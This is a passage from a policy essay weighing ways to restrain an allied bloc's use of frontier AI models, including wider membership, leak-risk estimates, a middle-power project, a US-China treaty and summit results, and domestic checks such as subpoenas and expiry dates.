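Repairs would make outsiders safer, but the same governments would still decide how the bloc uses its models. Admitting some of the outsiders might change that, because a new member may object to abuses that the others would tolerate. But each new member is also one more government that can leak a model, delay a decision or misuse the system.

### What one more member adds

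The most useful new member would have different interests from the others and independent institutions at home. Many candidates have only one of these. Qatar disagrees with Washington on many subjects, but its courts and newspapers can't do much if the emir goes along with an abuse. New Zealand has independent courts and a free press, but its government sees most security questions much as Australia's does.

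Adding Brazil would make the circle both wider and more mixed. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had spied on President Dilma Rousseff and on Petrobras, the state oil company. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington, and Brazil and Germany sponsored a resolution on digital privacy that the UN General Assembly adopted that December. Brazil had strong reason to object but could not make the United States stop spying.

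The most obvious risk of a wider circle is leaks. Suppose, for illustration, that each member holds a copy of a model and has a 3% chance of leaking it while it is still dangerous, independently of the others. With n members, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97^n, or about 6% for two members, 26% for ten and 46% for twenty. A thief would also look for the weakest member. If one of the ten had a 15% chance of leaking its copy instead of 3%, the total would rise from 26% to 35%.

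Adding members also slows decisions. If each government has an independent 95% chance of agreeing to an urgent measure in time, and all must agree, a group of two will succeed 90% of the time, a group of ten 60% and a group of twenty 36%. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, warn that lengthy consensus processes have hampered some earlier multinational projects. Deadlock does less harm if a dangerous use needs many votes to start but only a few to stop.

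To compare these risks with the benefit, suppose the host state has a 10% chance of attempting an abuse that would do 100 units of harm. A new member with its own copy has a 3% chance of a leak that does 30 units of harm, and a 1% chance of an abuse of its own that does 50, so admitting it adds about 1.4 units of expected harm. To be worth admitting, it needs at least a 14% chance of stopping an abuse by the host that everyone else would let through. An ally that objects half the time, and whose objections succeed one time in ten, has only a 5% chance. If its objections succeeded half the time, it would have a 25% chance and would be worth admitting.

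Adding a member is much less risky if it only receives reports about what the system can do and how its owners use it. A leaked report might do 1 unit of harm instead of 30, and nobody can launch a cyberattack with a report. The total expected harm would be about 0.5 units if twenty governments received reports, compared with about 24 if they ran their own copies. The reports would have to leave out details that help attackers, and a government that only reads them has less power to resist, but it can still warn a court, a newspaper or a better-equipped ally.

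Testing access falls between the two, because testers can work on the developer's premises without leaving with a copy of the model. Running a model on the host state's servers also does, since it keeps the weights out of other governments' hands but lets the host cut off those governments' access. If allies had their own copies, the host couldn't take them back, but it also couldn't recover a copy that was stolen.

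### Adding non-aligned states

In a footnote to their plan for a project among middle powers, Abecassis and colleagues argue for mixed membership. They say a single state faces few internal constraints on keeping a technology to itself, whereas members with differing strategic interests make "blanket withholding harder to sustain". Ryan argues that the countries most exposed to cyberattack should have a central role in setting standards, which also supports mixed membership.

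Some non-aligned governments also depend less on Washington than its allies do. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. A government that can turn to Chinese models risks less if it complains about an American abuse.

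The main weakness is that the same ties make leaks more likely, or at least make Washington fear them. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian missiles, and would surely hesitate to give a frontier cyber model to a government that runs its ministries on a Chinese cloud.

A non-aligned member might also protect only itself. India would have good reason to block a plan to spy on Indians, but might support one to spy on Pakistan. Admitting both countries would help, but only if they could agree on other matters.

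### Open membership on published conditions

Amodei's coalition would gradually admit any country that met its standards. Publishing the conditions for entry shows outsiders what they need to do to join, and makes it harder for members to reject a country just because it would be difficult to work with.

The members still have to honour their own conditions. The European Union set out its entry criteria in 1993, but any member can veto an applicant. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005, and Greece blocked it for years over its name. After the country changed its name, Bulgaria held it up over history and language. An AI bloc could avoid this by letting an independent panel decide who qualifies.

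Hungary's record in the EU suggests that conditions also have to apply after entry. They have to apply to the host state too. If the bloc required members to be liberal democracies by V-Dem's classification, the United States would not currently qualify. A bloc could hardly expel the country where most of the models are. It could suspend that country's votes or stop shipping it chipmaking equipment, but only if the other members were willing to accept the consequences.

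Open membership also makes the leak problem worse, because the bloc can't limit its size. Open membership therefore suits sharing information and testing much better than sharing copies of the weights.

### A separate project by middle powers

Middle powers could instead build frontier AI of their own. Abecassis and colleagues want them to pool their computers, researchers and data. In Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose a similar plan for an international public-private laboratory. They model it on Airbus, which governments set up because no single European aircraft maker could compete with Boeing.

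A model that belonged to Europe and Canada would be the most direct answer to the objection's second premise, that allies depend on the host state, because Washington could not switch it off. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* explains how members could share the work without depending on one another either. Training a model is a large one-time cost, like writing a book, while running it is like printing copies. Countries could therefore train a model together and then each run it on their own computers. But each country's copy would need guarding, so the calculation of leak risk for ten members would apply in full.

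The cost is daunting. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and a leading computer cluster about $21 billion. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts a whole project at roughly $500 billion over four years. That includes:

- $275–300 billion for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them;
- $65 billion for staff, many of them hired from American laboratories;
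- $80 billion for energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters on side, which he frankly calls bribes.

His figure is much higher mainly because it covers everything, while theirs cover one run and one cluster. But they also disagree about strategy. Abecassis and colleagues think members need not match American spending, because they can bet on new methods, and that even a project that fell short of the frontier would strengthen their bargaining position. Leicht thinks such a project is not worth having for this purpose. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best models, having weaker ones won't make up for losing them, and if it doesn't, countries can simply import the best.

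That seems too strong where the aim is to restrain the host state. An ally whose own model was six months behind could still use it to investigate an attack or repair its networks after Washington cut off its access. It would be weaker than the United States but much better off than a country with no model of its own.

The project's main weakness is that it would need American chips. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. Together they would have at least 500,000, about a sixth of Leicht's three million, and even these rely on American suppliers. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold Dutch machines and other supplies if Washington blocked the sales. He calls this a highly risky bet.

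Members might also leave. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, given their security ties to the United States. Washington could offer any member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He suggests making members commit most of their money irrevocably. But he concludes, "In the real world, none of this will happen."

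If it did happen, the countries still outside would have a second supplier and might get better terms from both, but they would also have a second club to worry about. Leicht would let later contributors buy guaranteed access but not full votes, to keep decisions quick.

### An agreement that includes the rival

China has a strong motive to oppose American misuse of AI that might harm it. It doesn't rely on American troops for protection, and it doesn't need Washington's permission to run its own models. But it doesn't know what the United States is building.

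Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would provide some. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, so they designed the treaty to halt dangerous development rather than to prevent coups. It limits training by the number of arithmetic operations involved:

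- Above 10^24 operations, training is forbidden. Some models from 2025 already exceeded this.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Developers must disclose their code and training data.
- Below 10^22, developers need no approval.

To stop governments from training AI in secret, the treaty would also ban clusters outside monitored sites if they were more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about half a million dollars in 2025.

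Under these rules, a president could hardly train a large new model in secret, but he could still use existing ones because the treaty mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues say that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. Adjusting an existing model to obey one person would probably take far fewer than 10^22 operations, so inspectors might never find out.

The treaty's council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would act only if both agreed. Each could also veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Special inspections of suspected violations need the council's approval, so under the general voting rule, either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Other governments could join the council later, or attend its debates by invitation. Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose access to AI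 chips that could help build superintelligence.

The researchers admit that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a good reply if superintelligence is near, but it is less reassuring to people whose own government is the problem, because neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to protect the other's citizens. Each might even overlook repression by the other in exchange for the same treatment.

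### What the United States and China have agreed

The talks so far have been much more modest. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents, and Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that a new dialogue would meet by November. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, officials still had to settle the details of the channel, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. It is unclear whether they have since done so.

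The clearest result of the meeting concerns military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi urged both countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

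BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't describe them. Bessent did not mention them in the remarks AsiaOne carried, so they may have little substance.

None of these reported results lets either country see the other's systems. The plan to share test methods, which VOA reported before the summit, wouldn't either, because a country can share a test without letting a rival run it on its models. Through an incident channel, each country would learn only what the other chose to reveal, and neither can verify that a human takes part in the other's military decisions.

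Other American policies are distancing the United States from China. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

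### Checks inside the host state

Unlike any ally, Congress and American courts can jail an official who lies to them, cut off money for a programme or order an agency to stop. Forethought therefore relies mainly on them, and Levinson and Pildes would give the opposition party more tools to investigate the government.

A possible example of such a tool comes from Germany, where a quarter of the members of parliament can force it to set up a committee of inquiry, even if the governing parties object. In the US Congress, the minority party usually can't issue subpoenas, which compel people to testify or hand over documents. A law could let it issue them for frontier AI and give it records of which agencies used the most computing power and what for. The law could also require two officials from different agencies to authorise the largest uses. These measures would need few extra copies of the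 model, so they would add little risk of a leak.

The weakness is that a would-be autocrat would attack these institutions first. Legislative checks on the American president weakened sharply in 2025. They may recover somewhat, since Trump's party lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), but a later election could reverse that recovery.

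American institutions also protect foreigners much less than they protect Americans. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. An AI system that read every message in Mexico might raise few problems under the US Constitution.

### Changing the bloc itself

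The bloc could keep its present members but give seats to legislatures and auditors as well as governments. Each country might send a minister, an opposition legislator and a public auditor, all entitled to the same reports, so that a friendly minister couldn't keep an abuse quiet. NATO already has a parliamentary assembly with members from several parties in each country, though it can only advise. More people would know the secrets, but they would need only information, which is the least harmful thing for the bloc to lose.

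Those people must also be free to publish. Google's security researchers normally give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they reveal it. The bloc could adopt a similar rule, under which its testers' findings would come out after 90 days unless a court or a large majority of members agreed to a delay. A government that wanted to hide an abuse would then have to persuade others instead of just withholding its consent. The rule would also help outsiders, who could at least read the findings.

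Allies would also need access that the host state can't revoke alone. The June order took effect at once, leaving them no time to prepare or appeal. The bloc could require 60 days' notice of any cut-off, with an exception for emergencies that most members recognise. If the model ran on American servers, allies would have to trust the US to follow that rule. An encrypted copy in an allied data centre would be more reliable, but it would give thieves another place to steal the model from. Congress would probably have to limit the president's export-control powers too, or he could override the agreement.

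Expiry dates would let allies end an existing power, which a veto alone can't do. If the president's authority to use a frontier model for surveillance ends after a year, any member can end it by refusing to renew it. Expiry doesn't guarantee a refusal, though. Congress put an end date on a major foreign surveillance power in 2008, then renewed the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The dates should apply to the host state's exceptional powers, not to the allies' access, or Washington could demand a concession at every renewal.

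### The options compared

These are rough judgements, and they assume that each arrangement works more or less as its supporters intend.

| Option | Abuse of members' own citizens | Abuse of outsiders | Leak or proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed bloc, as in 2026 | Little protection, since allies have few means to object | Very little protection | Fairly low while American companies keep the weights |
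| Closed bloc with new rules | Better, because opposition parties and auditors see the evidence | Slightly better, because testers can publish | Higher if allies hold copies |
| Adding non-aligned states | Little change | Better for the states that join, less certain for others | Higher, especially if they have close ties to rivals |
| Open membership on conditions | Better if the conditions also bind the host state | Better for countries that can qualify | Very high if every member gets a copy, low if they get reports |
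| Middle-power project | Allies can resist Washington, but their own governments gain a powerful tool | A second supplier, and a second possible abuser | Higher, with another frontier model to guard |
| Agreement with the rival | Little protection against existing models | Some restraint on new models, but two states dominate | Low for new models, though inspections may expose secrets |
| Checks inside the host state | The best protection for Americans while institutions work, little for allies' citizens | Weak | Very low |

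Some of these options can easily be combined. Congress could write the 90-day publication rule and the expiry dates into American law, and the bloc could send its reports to non-aligned governments without giving them a copy of anything. A separate middle-power project is harder to combine with the rest, because allies already threatening to withhold chipmaking machines to protect that project would find it harder to use the same threat against an abuse in Washington.
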